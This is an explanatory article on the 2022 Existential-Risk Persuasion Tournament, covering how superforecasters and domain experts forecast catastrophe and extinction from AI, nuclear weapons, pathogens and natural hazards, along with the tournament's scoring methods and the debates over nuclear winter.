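# How forecasters ranked AI, nuclear and biological extinction risk in the 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament

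## How the 2022 tournament worked and what it asked

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use better predictions, ran the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting contest, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated how likely AI, nuclear weapons, disease and natural hazards were to kill a tenth of humanity, or nearly all of it, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people who had been among the most accurate in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 were experts on the risks. The experts' final estimates were much higher than the superforecasters', though both groups ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction.

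The contest grew out of the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who runs the institute with Josh Rosenberg and the economist Ezra Karger. In Tetlock's earlier tournaments, people predicted things like the winner of a foreign election or the price of gold, and were ranked once the answers were known. This method doesn't work for extinction, because the answers arrive decades too late or never. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed a new kind of tournament that would get around the problem, partly by scoring people on how well they predicted one another's forecasts.

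Karger explained why the tournament was created in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When he and Tetlock applied for their grant in the summer of 2021, the best-known figures came from a table of personal estimates in *The Precipice*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. COVID-19 had just drawn attention to pandemics, and some people claimed to have predicted it. Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of many experts across many risks, but found scattered reports and a quick poll taken at a conference. Definitions also varied widely, and "AI risk" could mean anything from annoyance to extinction. The team spent about six months writing definitions before anyone made a forecast.

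### Who took part

The superforecasters came through Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote up the tournament's biological forecasts with the institute, they had either been identified as superforecasters in a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues or been top performers in the company's later contests. Most questions in those contests resolved within two years. Nobody in either group could yet have a record on forecasts to 2100.

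The institute recruited experts by advertising and by writing to organisations working on existential risk, academic departments and research labs. It also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that takes extinction risk unusually seriously. It does not treat the people who signed up as representative of their fields. According to the full report, as quoted in a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, two analysts independently sorted applicants into types of expert by publication record and work history, and a third settled disagreements after a group discussion.

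Biorisk and nuclear experts together made up less than a third of the tournament's 80 experts. Williams counts 14 biorisk experts: eight graduate students, four policy researchers, two medical doctors, a professor and two people in advisory or strategic posts (a few held more than one role). Six worked in health security and only one in synthetic biology. Karger put the number of nuclear experts at "10ish". The other experts included AI specialists and general existential-risk experts, who study threats to humanity as a whole rather than a single hazard.

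Who counts as a "domain expert" therefore depends on the question. A scholar of nuclear strategy is a domain expert on nuclear war and a non-domain expert on AI, while an AI researcher is the reverse. The domain experts' forecasts for AI and nuclear war come from different people, and the nuclear group was rather small. The superforecasters were the same group for every question. The institute also asked similar questions of members of the public it found online, but they took no part in the team stages.

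### From lone forecasts to mixed teams

Participants first entered probabilities and wrote a rationale, a short account of their reasons, without seeing other participants' forecasts. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on an initial forecast for one pandemic question.

In the second stage, the organisers put superforecasters and experts in separate teams. Each expert team mixed people from all the fields, so an AI researcher might argue with a virologist. Team members read one another's forecasts and reasons, revised their own forecasts and sometimes answered further questions.

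In the third stage, which gave the tournament the "persuasion" in its name, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with a team of experts, let them argue, and asked everyone to forecast again. In the fourth, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and discussion and had a last chance to update. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's web page *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. That page swaps the sizes of the two groups.

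Besides their individual forecasts, team members produced a team forecast and a shared wiki page for it. The page was supposed to give the strongest argument for the team's median, the reasons for higher and lower figures that members found plausible, and the main points of disagreement. Most of what is known about participants' reasoning comes from these pages. Williams warns that people contributed to them unevenly, so they are not a full record of opinion. Karger estimated that participants wrote more than five million words in total.

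Several participants commented under the institute's announcement, and their accounts suggest the discussion was less lively than a debate. It took place in comment threads, with no live conversation. One participant had "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" for teammates and remembered that replies often took more than a week. Another kept wanting to set up calls to dig into the disagreements. A commenter citing the full report gives dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. These accounts come from a few people who chose to comment, but they matter because the institute found that participants changed their minds little, and a slow text forum is a weak test of whether argument can persuade people.

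### What counted as catastrophe and as extinction

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, counts 59 questions in the tournament. Everyone had to answer the core questions about the risks. Each participant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, which gave the institute forecasts it could check within a few years. Participants could answer more than their selection, and a few answered every question. The shorter-run questions covered such topics as the cost of the largest AI training run, deaths from malaria, and the year in which an AI system would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers.

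The core questions used two thresholds. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, measured against the population at the start of that period. With about eight billion people alive in 2022, 10% was about 800 million. Extinction meant that the world population had fallen below 5,000, even if some people survived.

The thresholds for catastrophe and extinction are far apart. A war that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million survivors, so it would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction. To meet the extinction threshold, a hazard must leave no more than about one person in every 1.6 million alive. A risk can therefore easily rank first on one measure but not on the other.

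The extinction question was also narrower than the tournament's name suggests. Writers on existential risk, including Ord, usually count outcomes in which people survive but lose any prospect of a good future, for example under permanent control by machines. Such an outcome would not have counted as extinction in the tournament if a few billion people were still alive. This is one reason the tournament's figures are not directly comparable with Ord's.

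Participants forecast both outcomes for these hazards:

- artificial intelligence
- nuclear weapons
- engineered pathogens, meaning disease agents that someone has genetically modified
- natural pathogens
- non-anthropogenic risks, such as asteroids, volcanoes and solar flares, with natural pathogens excluded

Participants also forecast the total risk from any cause. The tournament had no extinction question about climate change, so a participant who feared that warming would cause human extinction could include that risk only in the total forecast. Karger mentioned climate change in the interview when listing the risks behind the core questions, but Williams names only AI, nuclear and biological risks as the man-made ones that the tournament asked about.

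### The pathogen questions

One part of the core set skipped the four stages because the organisers worried about information hazards, meaning knowledge that does harm by spreading. The tournament rewarded people for writing detailed, convincing explanations, and a convincing explanation of how a modified virus could kill a tenth of humanity might help someone build one. The 2022 plan by Karger and colleagues had already listed information hazards among the ten main problems of designing such a tournament.

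The institute asked about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens only in two surveys, one before the tournament and one after it. Participants gave numbers without rationales and did not discuss them in their teams. They did openly discuss the probability that an engineered pathogen, or a natural one, would kill more than 1% of humans within five years. Clancy reproduces the wording of these two milder questions. Participants also debated questions on laboratory escapes and the use of biological weapons.

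By the end, participants had spent months on related subjects, so their second survey answers were not entirely spontaneous. But no one had challenged those particular numbers, and no written argument supports them. According to Williams, all 89 superforecasters and 14 biorisk experts completed the first survey, but only 73 superforecasters and seven biorisk experts completed the second. The domain experts' final figure for extinction by disease therefore comes from seven people, which is a weak basis for ranking it against other risks.

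### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

The organisers offered participants between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on how much they engaged and how accurate they were. Part of the money was in prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates. Such prizes don't encourage accurate forecasts about 2100, and nobody would be alive to collect one for correctly forecasting extinction. The institute therefore also experimented with bonuses for writing persuasive rationales and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

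The second of these is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). In the basic version, the organiser splits good forecasters into two separate teams and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Each person's prize is inversely proportional to the square of their error.

Suppose five people on the other team put the chance of some disaster at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 2% and 10%. Their median, the middle value, is 0.5%. Someone who predicted a median of 1% is off by 0.5 percentage points, which gives a squared error of 0.25. Someone who predicted 3% is off by 2.5 points, for a squared error of 6.25. The second squared error is 25 times the first, so the first person's prize is 25 times as large. The organiser can calculate the prizes the same day, without waiting to see whether the disaster happens.

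Karger and colleagues use a simple example to explain why this should reward truth and not mere conformity. Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if all three give the same figure. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three say zero, none of them gains by switching, so that outcome is stable. Agreement on either of the other figures is stable for the same reason. Now suppose Anna always does the work, Bob and Charlie know someone does, and all three expect careful work to lead to the same figure. Agreement on 500 million is then the only stable outcome.

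Much depends on the last assumption, which is reasonable for questions on which careful people tend to converge, but much less so for the danger from AI, where two groups of careful people still disagreed widely at the end of the tournament. A forecaster who thinks the other group is biased scores best by predicting that bias. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose using only forecasters with strong track records. The tournament could not fully do this, because its experts had qualified through their careers rather than a record of accurate forecasts.

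The method has some experimental support. In a randomised study, people under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as people scored against real outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group with no such incentive. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, calls the results very promising but notes that respondents in that study predicted the forecasts of a separate panel of superforecasters, not each other's. It remains unclear whether the method works as well in other settings. A second study, on the effects of 13 US policies against COVID-19, had no observable outcome to check against. Neither study tested forecasts that run for most of a century.

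Participants made these predictions in addition to their own forecasts. The published extinction probabilities are what participants reported as their own beliefs. The institute is testing the reciprocal scores, a separate measure, as an early sign of whose long-range forecasts deserve trust.

### Why the results are medians

The published figure for each group is normally its median, which is less distorted by a few very high forecasts than the mean is. The five made-up forecasts above have a median of 0.5% but a mean of 2.58%, almost entirely because one person said 10%. Forecasts of rare events are prone to this distortion because they can be far above 0.5% but only slightly below it. However, the median doesn't show how many people in the group thought the risk was much higher.

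The tournament's median forecasts for separate hazards also need not sum to its median for total extinction risk. If three forecasters each give a 6% chance of extinction to a different hazard and zero to the other two, the median for each hazard is zero, but the median for extinction from any cause is 6%. The figures may also not sum because each hazard had a different group of domain experts.

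## How each group ranked the risks

The superforecasters ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction by 2100, at 0.38%, followed by nuclear weapons at 0.074%, engineered pathogens at 0.01%, non-anthropogenic risks such as asteroids at 0.0043% and natural pathogens at 0.0018%. The domain experts also ranked AI first, at 3%, but they put pathogens second, at 1.01%, and nuclear weapons third, at 0.55%. They gave all three risks higher probabilities than the superforecasters did.

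These are the best-known numbers from the tournament, but the ranking of the risks changes for earlier dates or for a catastrophe that most people survive.

### The superforecasters' forecasts

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, gives the superforecasters' medians for every hazard. Of the 89 superforecasters, 88 answered the questions on AI and nuclear weapons. The pathogen figures stop at 2100 and come from the survey after the tournament, which fewer people completed. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams says in one place that 73 superforecasters completed the survey and in another that 77 did.

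| Hazard | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | – | – | 0.8% | – | – | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | – | – | 1% | – | – | 0.0018% |
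| Non-anthropogenic risks | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

At every date, the superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons as the most likely cause of a catastrophe, meaning the death of a tenth of humanity. They put the probability by 2100 at 4% for nuclear weapons, 2.13% for AI and 1.8% for the two kinds of pathogen combined. They ranked AI above nuclear weapons only for extinction.

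The superforecasters' ranking of extinction risks depended on the date. They gave nuclear weapons a one in 100,000 chance of causing extinction by 2030, and AI one in a million. They also ranked AI below the category of non-anthropogenic risks, such as asteroids and volcanoes, which they put at one in 250,000. For extinction by 2050, their estimate for AI was three times the nuclear figure, and for 2100 it was about five times. Hadshar describes AI's lead at both dates as roughly an order of magnitude, which overstates it, since an order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

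AI overtakes other risks in the later forecasts because its estimated probability grows much faster with time. All the forecasts are cumulative, so the one for 2100 includes everything that might happen before then. Forecasting closed about eight years before the end of 2030 and 78 years before the end of 2100, so a hazard with the same small chance of occurring every year would be nearly ten times as likely to occur by the later date.

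As the forecast period lengthens, the superforecasters' figure for non-anthropogenic extinction grows by a factor of about 11, much as one would expect for asteroids. Their figure for nuclear catastrophe grows eightfold, which works out at between 0.05% and 0.06% a year throughout, so they apparently treated it as a roughly steady danger. Their figure for AI catastrophe grows more than 200-fold, and their figure for AI extinction grows 3,800-fold. Of the 0.38% they gave for AI extinction, 0.35 percentage points fall after 2050.

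The nuclear extinction figure also grows by a factor of 74, faster than it would if the danger were steady. The superforecasters may have expected later nuclear wars to be deadlier. But the 2030 figure is one in 100,000, and people choosing among numbers that small may just pick a convenient round number.

The two kinds of pathogen also swap places between the catastrophe and extinction rankings. The superforecasters thought a natural pathogen slightly more likely than an engineered one to cause a catastrophe, but an engineered one more than five times as likely to cause extinction. Natural pathogens drop furthest between the two rankings, from 20 times as likely as the non-anthropogenic risks to kill a tenth of humanity to less than half as likely to kill nearly everyone.

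It is less clear how firmly the superforecasters ranked pathogens below nuclear weapons. Williams reports that their median for extinction from engineered pathogens fell by an order of magnitude between the two surveys, so it must have started at around 0.1%, close to their final figure for nuclear weapons. The drop is not due to people leaving the tournament, because it remains when Williams counts only those who completed both surveys. Nobody wrote rationales for these answers, so there is no record of why the superforecasters changed their minds.

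AI's lead over pathogens looks much more solid, although it could in principle have come from comparing 88 people's answers on AI with a smaller group's answers on disease. Hadshar reports that the 78 superforecasters who answered the later survey's questions on AI had a median tournament forecast of 0.225% for AI extinction by 2100. This is lower than the full group's 0.38% but still more than 20 times the figure for engineered pathogens.

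The institute asked separately about extinction from any cause. The superforecasters' median was 1%, more than double the sum of their medians for the individual hazards, about 0.47%. For catastrophe the two figures are much closer, with an overall median of 9.05% and a sum of 7.98%. Medians don't have to add up, so the extra half a percentage point for extinction may be an artefact. The superforecasters may also have been allowing for causes the tournament did not name.

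### The domain experts' forecasts

The domain experts' medians come from separate write-ups by speciality: Hadshar's for AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's for nuclear weapons and Williams's for pathogens.

| Hazard | Experts answering | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
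| AI | 30 (29 on extinction) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 13 | 1% | 3.4% | 8% | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 7 | – | – | 3% | – | – | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 7 | – | – | 0.85% | – | – | 0.01% |
| Non-anthropogenic risks | – | – | – | 0.09% | – | – | – |

The 0.09% for non-anthropogenic catastrophe is second-hand, from a blog post, *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023). The post's other expert figures for single hazards match the institute's, but it gives the experts' total chance of catastrophe by 2100 as 28.95%, where the institute gives 20%, so the 0.09% may be unreliable. It is also unclear who would count as a domain expert here, because the organisers sorted their experts into AI, nuclear, biological, climate and general groups, with no group for asteroids or volcanoes.

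In this table, the experts ranked AI as the greatest risk by 2100 for both catastrophe and extinction, whereas the superforecasters' top risk differed between the two. The experts' ranking was different for earlier dates. For 2030, they rated the risk of catastrophe from nuclear weapons almost three times as high as that from AI, and put the risk of extinction at 0.02% for each. By 2050, they ranked AI above nuclear weapons on both outcomes. The AI experts also expected the danger sooner than the superforecasters did, placing more than a third of their extinction risk to 2100 before 2050, compared with about 8% for the superforecasters.

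AI specialists supplied the first row of this table, nuclear specialists the second and biorisk specialists the next two, so the order down a column is not a ranking that any one group of experts gave. Suppose an AI researcher puts the risk of extinction at 3% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear weapons, while a nuclear scholar puts it at 0.2% from AI and 0.55% from nuclear weapons. A table that takes each person's answer in their own field would show 3% for AI and 0.55% for nuclear weapons, even though the nuclear scholar ranked nuclear weapons above AI.

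People may also enter a field because they already think its subject is dangerous. If so, the forecast in each row would be higher than that of experts in general, by an amount that varies between rows. The nuclear forecasts allow a partial check, because the institute reports them for several groups. On the nuclear question, the non-domain experts are the specialists in AI, biology and climate.

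| Group, on nuclear weapons | People answering | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Domain experts | 13 | 1% | 3.4% | 8% | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| Non-domain experts | 45 (44 on extinction) | 1.4% | 4% | 8% | 0.01% | 0.071% | 0.19% |
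| General existential-risk experts | 15 (14 on extinction) | 1% | 3.08% | 7.24% | 0.03% | 0.17% | 0.7% |
| Members of the public | 478 | 4% | 6% | 10% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

The nuclear specialists were no more worried about a nuclear catastrophe than the other experts. All three expert groups put the chance by 2100 at between 7% and 8%, and the non-domain experts gave higher figures than the specialists for 2030 and 2050. The specialists' median for extinction was nearly three times that of the non-domain experts, though the general existential-risk experts' was higher still. The specialists thus agreed with the non-domain experts about the chance of an enormous war but were more inclined to think it might kill everyone. With only 13 specialists, that difference is suggestive at most.

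The members of the non-domain group also change with the hazard. The general existential-risk experts are the only expert group in the nuclear table made up of the same people for every hazard, and there were only 15 of them.

Members of the public gave the highest estimates of any group. They put the risk of nuclear extinction by 2030 at 1%, a thousand times the superforecasters' figure, and gave the same 1% for 2050, even though that period is 20 years longer. They seem to have chosen the smallest percentage that came naturally, and they had no team discussion to prompt them to reconsider.

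Pooling all the experts keeps the group's membership constant. In its announcement of the results, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. AI specialists were the largest group among the experts, so their views count for more in the pool than those of the nuclear or biorisk specialists.

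The medians for nuclear catastrophe include 73 of the 80 experts across the three expert groups, far more than would have remained at the end with a dropout rate of 51%. Presumably the institute kept the last forecasts of people who had dropped out. If so, some of the "final" expert forecasts come from people who never saw the other side's arguments.

### Where pathogens stand among the experts

Williams writes that every group, including the domain experts, thought biological risk less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause either catastrophe or extinction. The experts' published figures support this for catastrophe, with 3.85% for engineered and natural pathogens combined, 8% for nuclear weapons and 12% for AI. But they contradict it for extinction, where the biorisk experts' 1.01% is nearly double the nuclear experts' 0.55%. Excluding natural pathogens makes almost no difference, because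 engineered ones alone account for 1%.

The statement could still be true of all the experts pooled together. A pooled median always lies between the lowest and highest medians of its subgroups, so the experts' pooled median for nuclear extinction must be between 0.19% and 0.7%. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, compared with up to 23 AI experts by Hadshar's count. If the other specialists gave pathogens much lower odds than the biorisk experts did, the pooled median for pathogens could easily fall below the one for nuclear extinction.

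When the domain experts are grouped by speciality, however, their published medians rank AI as the greatest extinction risk, followed by pathogens and then nuclear weapons. This does not match Williams's statement. Williams may have used the order for catastrophe, or the order for the pooled experts, instead.

The middle of that order could easily change, because a median of seven answers is the fourth-highest answer, and one person changing sides can move it to a neighbouring value. AI's first place is more secure, but its lead shrinks in a closer comparison. The 21 AI experts whom Hadshar could match to the final survey had a median of 2% for AI extinction in the tournament, which is twice their figure for engineered pathogens rather than three times.

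The biorisk experts' figure is also high for only one outcome. The tournament's questions about a milder outcome, a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years, let readers compare both groups' forecasts at three levels of severity.

| Outcome by 2100 | Engineered: superforecasters | Engineered: biorisk experts | Natural: superforecasters | Natural: biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
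| More than 1% of humanity dies | 4% | 10.25% | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| More than 10% dies | 0.8% | 3% | 1% | 0.85% |
| Extinction | 0.01% | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

At the mildest level, the experts' figures are two to three times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters' median is a little higher than the experts' for a natural pathogen killing a tenth of humanity, the only such case in these tables. For extinction from engineered pathogens, the experts' figure is a hundred times the superforecasters'.

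Participants discussed the 1% questions in their teams but answered the two more severe ones privately, so some of the jump may come from the change of format. Most of it must come from a belief about engineered pathogens, because the biorisk experts' estimate for natural pathogens falls 85-fold from the death of a tenth of humanity to extinction, while their estimate for engineered ones falls only threefold.

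### How likely a catastrophe is to become extinction

Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure makes these differences easier to see. The result is roughly the chance that a catastrophe, once it has happened, goes on to kill nearly everyone. This assumes that any hazard that drives humanity extinct also kills a tenth of it within five years.

| Hazard, by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
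|---|---|---|
| AI | 18% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | 2% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 33% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.2% | 1% |
| Non-anthropogenic risks | 9% | – |

Superforecasters thought AI was about half as likely as nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe, but about five times as likely to cause extinction. The ranking switched because they apparently thought an AI catastrophe was nearly ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction.

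The domain experts' forecasts put the risk of extinction from AI at about five and a half times the risk from nuclear war, almost the same ratio as the superforecasters'. The experts rated an AI catastrophe one and a half times as likely as a nuclear one, and their forecasts imply that it would be between three and four times as likely to lead to extinction. The two groups therefore had quite different views of how AI and nuclear war compare, despite their similar ratios for extinction.

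The engineered-pathogen row is the most surprising. On the biorisk experts' figures, an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would have a one-in-three chance of killing nearly everyone. That is higher than the AI experts' corresponding figure for AI. On the superforecasters' figures, the chance is about one in 80. The biorisk experts' estimate is weakly supported because it comes from only seven people's private answers.

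The superforecasters' ratio for AI rises from 1% by 2030 to 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100. They evidently thought humanity would be much more likely to survive an AI catastrophe in the next few years than one late in the century. The AI experts' ratio rises from about 6% by 2030 to 22% by 2050, then barely changes. The superforecasters' ratio for nuclear weapons also rises, but only from 0.2% to about 2%.

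Each of these percentages is a ratio of two medians, which is not the same as the median of the forecasters' own ratios. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 4% and 10%, and the corresponding chance of extinction at 0.9%, 0.04% and 0.5%. Their own ratios are 90%, 1% and 5%, with a median of 5%. But dividing their median for extinction (0.5%) by their median for catastrophe (4%) gives 12.5%, which doesn't match any forecaster's ratio.

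The ratio could also mislead if a hazard drove humanity extinct slowly. A decline over several generations might never kill a tenth of the population within five years, so it would count as an extinction but not as a catastrophe. The ratio would then overstate how often catastrophes lead to extinction.

The estimates for AI and nuclear weapons differ so much that neither problem is likely to reverse the pattern. Both problems are still good reasons not to treat 18% as a forecast anyone made.

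### How far apart the groups were

The size of the disagreement between domain experts and superforecasters depends on whether one measures it as a difference or a ratio. The table gives both for the groups' median forecasts of outcomes by 2100.

| Hazard, by 2100 | Catastrophe: difference in percentage points | Catastrophe: experts' figure as a multiple | Extinction: difference in percentage points | Extinction: experts' figure as a multiple |
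|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 9.9 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.48 | 7.4 |
| Pathogens, both kinds | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 84 |

The groups were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, for both outcomes. Measured as a ratio, the gap on extinction was about the same for AI and nuclear weapons, and more than ten times as large for pathogens.

Percentage points are the better measure for deciding what to do. In a population of eight billion, the 2.6-point difference between experts and superforecasters on AI extinction amounts to about 210 million expected deaths. The difference is about 80 million for pathogens and 38 million for nuclear weapons. Which group is right therefore matters most for AI.

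Ratios show more clearly how differently the two groups read the evidence. To move from 0.38% to the experts' 3% on AI, a superforecaster would need to see evidence about eight times as likely in a world where AI is going to cause extinction as in one where it isn't. For nuclear weapons, the evidence would need to be about as strong. For pathogens, it would have to be roughly 85 times as likely, although the true figure could be much smaller or larger because there were only seven biorisk experts.

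The gap between experts and superforecasters also depends on the date. Both groups considered the risk of AI extinction by 2030 tiny, but the experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters'. The ratio falls to 37 for 2050 and about eight for 2100, while the difference in percentage points grows from 0.02 to 2.6. For nuclear extinction the ratio also falls with later dates, from 20 to about seven, but for nuclear catastrophe it stays near two.

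The experts and superforecasters disagreed about AI mainly over whether a catastrophe would happen. On nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, they disagreed more over whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. The experts thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. They thought an AI catastrophe 5.6 times as likely, but only 1.4 times as likely to lead to extinction if it happened. They thought a nuclear catastrophe twice as likely, and nearly four times as likely to lead to extinction. They thought a catastrophe from engineered pathogens about four times as likely, and 27 times as likely to lead to extinction.

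The gap between domain experts and superforecasters on nuclear risk widened as the outcome became more severe. Their medians were nearly the same for the probability that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030, at 4.5% for the experts and 4% for the superforecasters. For nuclear catastrophe by the same date, the experts' figure was twice the superforecasters', and for extinction it was 20 times as high. Only four nuclear experts answered the question about 1,000 deaths, but the pattern fits the results from the larger samples.

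The institute similarly suggests, based on its figures for 2100, that the groups may have disagreed less about the chance of nuclear conflict than about nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause.

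## Why nuclear war and pathogens were judged unlikely to kill everyone

To forecast nuclear extinction, participants had to estimate the chance of an enormous nuclear war and the chance that fewer than 5,000 people would survive it. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the teams' rationales for the arguments that were most common or seemed most important. The teams disagreed about how to estimate the chance of war, but many forecasters thought even a terrible one would leave far more than 5,000 survivors. The superforecasters put the chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 at 0.074%.

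### Counting nuclear wars that haven't happened

Forecasters often start from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened before. For nuclear catastrophe, the most common base rate was zero, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Other forecasters counted any hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gave one or two events in 77 years, depending on whether they treated the two bombings as one. Some seemed to exclude the Second World War as an outlier, again giving a count of zero.

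One hostile use of nuclear weapons in 77 years is a rate of 1.3% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one more by 2100 would be about 64%. Counting two past uses instead of one would raise it to about 87%. A forecaster would still have to estimate how often such use would grow into a war that killed 800 million people. If that happened about one time in 16, the 64% chance of use would give the superforecasters' 4% estimate for catastrophe.

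A count of zero is harder to work with, because it doesn't mean that the risk is zero. Some forecasters used the rule of three, a statistical shortcut for events that have never occurred. It divides three by the number of years without the event, so 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe gives 3/77, or about 3.9% a year. At that yearly risk, the chance of getting through all 77 years without a catastrophe is (1 − 0.039)^77, or about 5%, so anyone who thinks the risk has been higher must believe that humanity has been very lucky.

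The figure of 3.9% a year is a very loose upper limit, since it would make a catastrophe by 2100 about 95% likely. The superforecasters' 4% is equivalent to roughly 0.05% a year. At that rate, the chance of seventy-seven years without a catastrophe would be 96%. It would still be 68% if the yearly risk were ten times as high, so the historical record is only weak evidence for the lower rate over the higher one. One team noted that estimates differed by "an order of magnitude, or even more" depending on the base rate used.

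Many forecasters also drew on the record of near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and later false alarms. Some listed the incidents and estimated the probability of each ending in nuclear war. Ten near misses in 77 years, each with a 1% chance of becoming a war, would imply about a 10% chance of war by 2100 if near misses continued at the same pace. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of war by 2100 would be about 64%. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and governments may have kept other incidents secret. One team reported that its members with higher forecasts gave more weight to near misses and to the failings of the leaders involved.

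Forecasters also disagreed about whether 2022 was an unusually dangerous time. The scenario they mentioned most was Russia using a nuclear weapon after a defeat in Ukraine or a threat to Vladimir Putin's rule. Others thought their teammates gave too much weight to recent news.

### Who would survive a nuclear war

Many forecasters thought killing a tenth of humanity would take either a large number of weapons aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter. Some therefore ruled out terrorism as a cause, because they couldn't imagine a terrorist group acquiring hundreds of warheads.

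Extinction would be far harder still. A war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and nobody would have much reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or an isolated Pacific island. Teams also named New Zealand, Madagascar and the highlands of Papua New Guinea as likely refuges, and one pointed out that Antarctica has about 5,000 people in summer. Some forecasters thought that even if a war eventually doomed humanity, more than 5,000 people could survive until the 2100 deadline. Ten of 161 participants put the chance of nuclear extinction at exactly zero.

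This argument is strong against extinction from the explosions themselves but weaker against effects that would reach places no one had bombed, so estimates of the extinction risk depended heavily on nuclear winter.

### Nuclear winter

In the 1980s, scientists warned in a series of studies that a large nuclear war could change the climate, as the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) recounts. Soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight. The ground below would cool, and harvests could fail thousands of miles from the nearest target.

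Participants disagreed widely about how likely nuclear war was to cause a catastrophic winter. Some believed that even a small exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, could cause one, while others doubted that a global war would. Sceptics questioned whether volcanic eruptions were a good guide to soot from burning cities. One team noted that arms control campaigners had done much of the research, but said it couldn't tell whether their campaigning had shaped the models or been inspired by them.

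These doubts probably help explain why the nuclear experts' and superforecasters' estimates differed only twofold for catastrophe but more than sevenfold for extinction.

Another tournament question, about which country would be the first to use a nuclear weapon against a nuclear power or its ally by 2030, suggests a modest disagreement about war. Both groups thought Russia the most likely, but the superforecasters gave a 97.3% chance that no country would do so and the experts 93.4%. The implied chances of use are 2.7% and 6.6%, a ratio of 2.4, though only four or five nuclear experts answered. The catastrophe question also counted deaths from nuclear winter, so the twofold gap between the groups' answers to it may already include some disagreement about nuclear winter.

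Scientists also remain divided. Ross (2025) explains in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the US Congress authorised a review of the evidence in 2021 and the National Academies published it in June 2025. The National Academies committee traced the path from the detonations to the effects on society and found major gaps at every stage. It concluded that two parts of the path were especially uncertain: the fires and the smoke they produce, and the later effects on ecosystems and economies, which depend on how people respond.

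The uncertainty also multiplies from one stage to the next. If researchers could estimate each of three stages only to within a factor of three, their final answer could be off by a factor of 27. The committee recommended projects to compare the models with one another. At the launch, it urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

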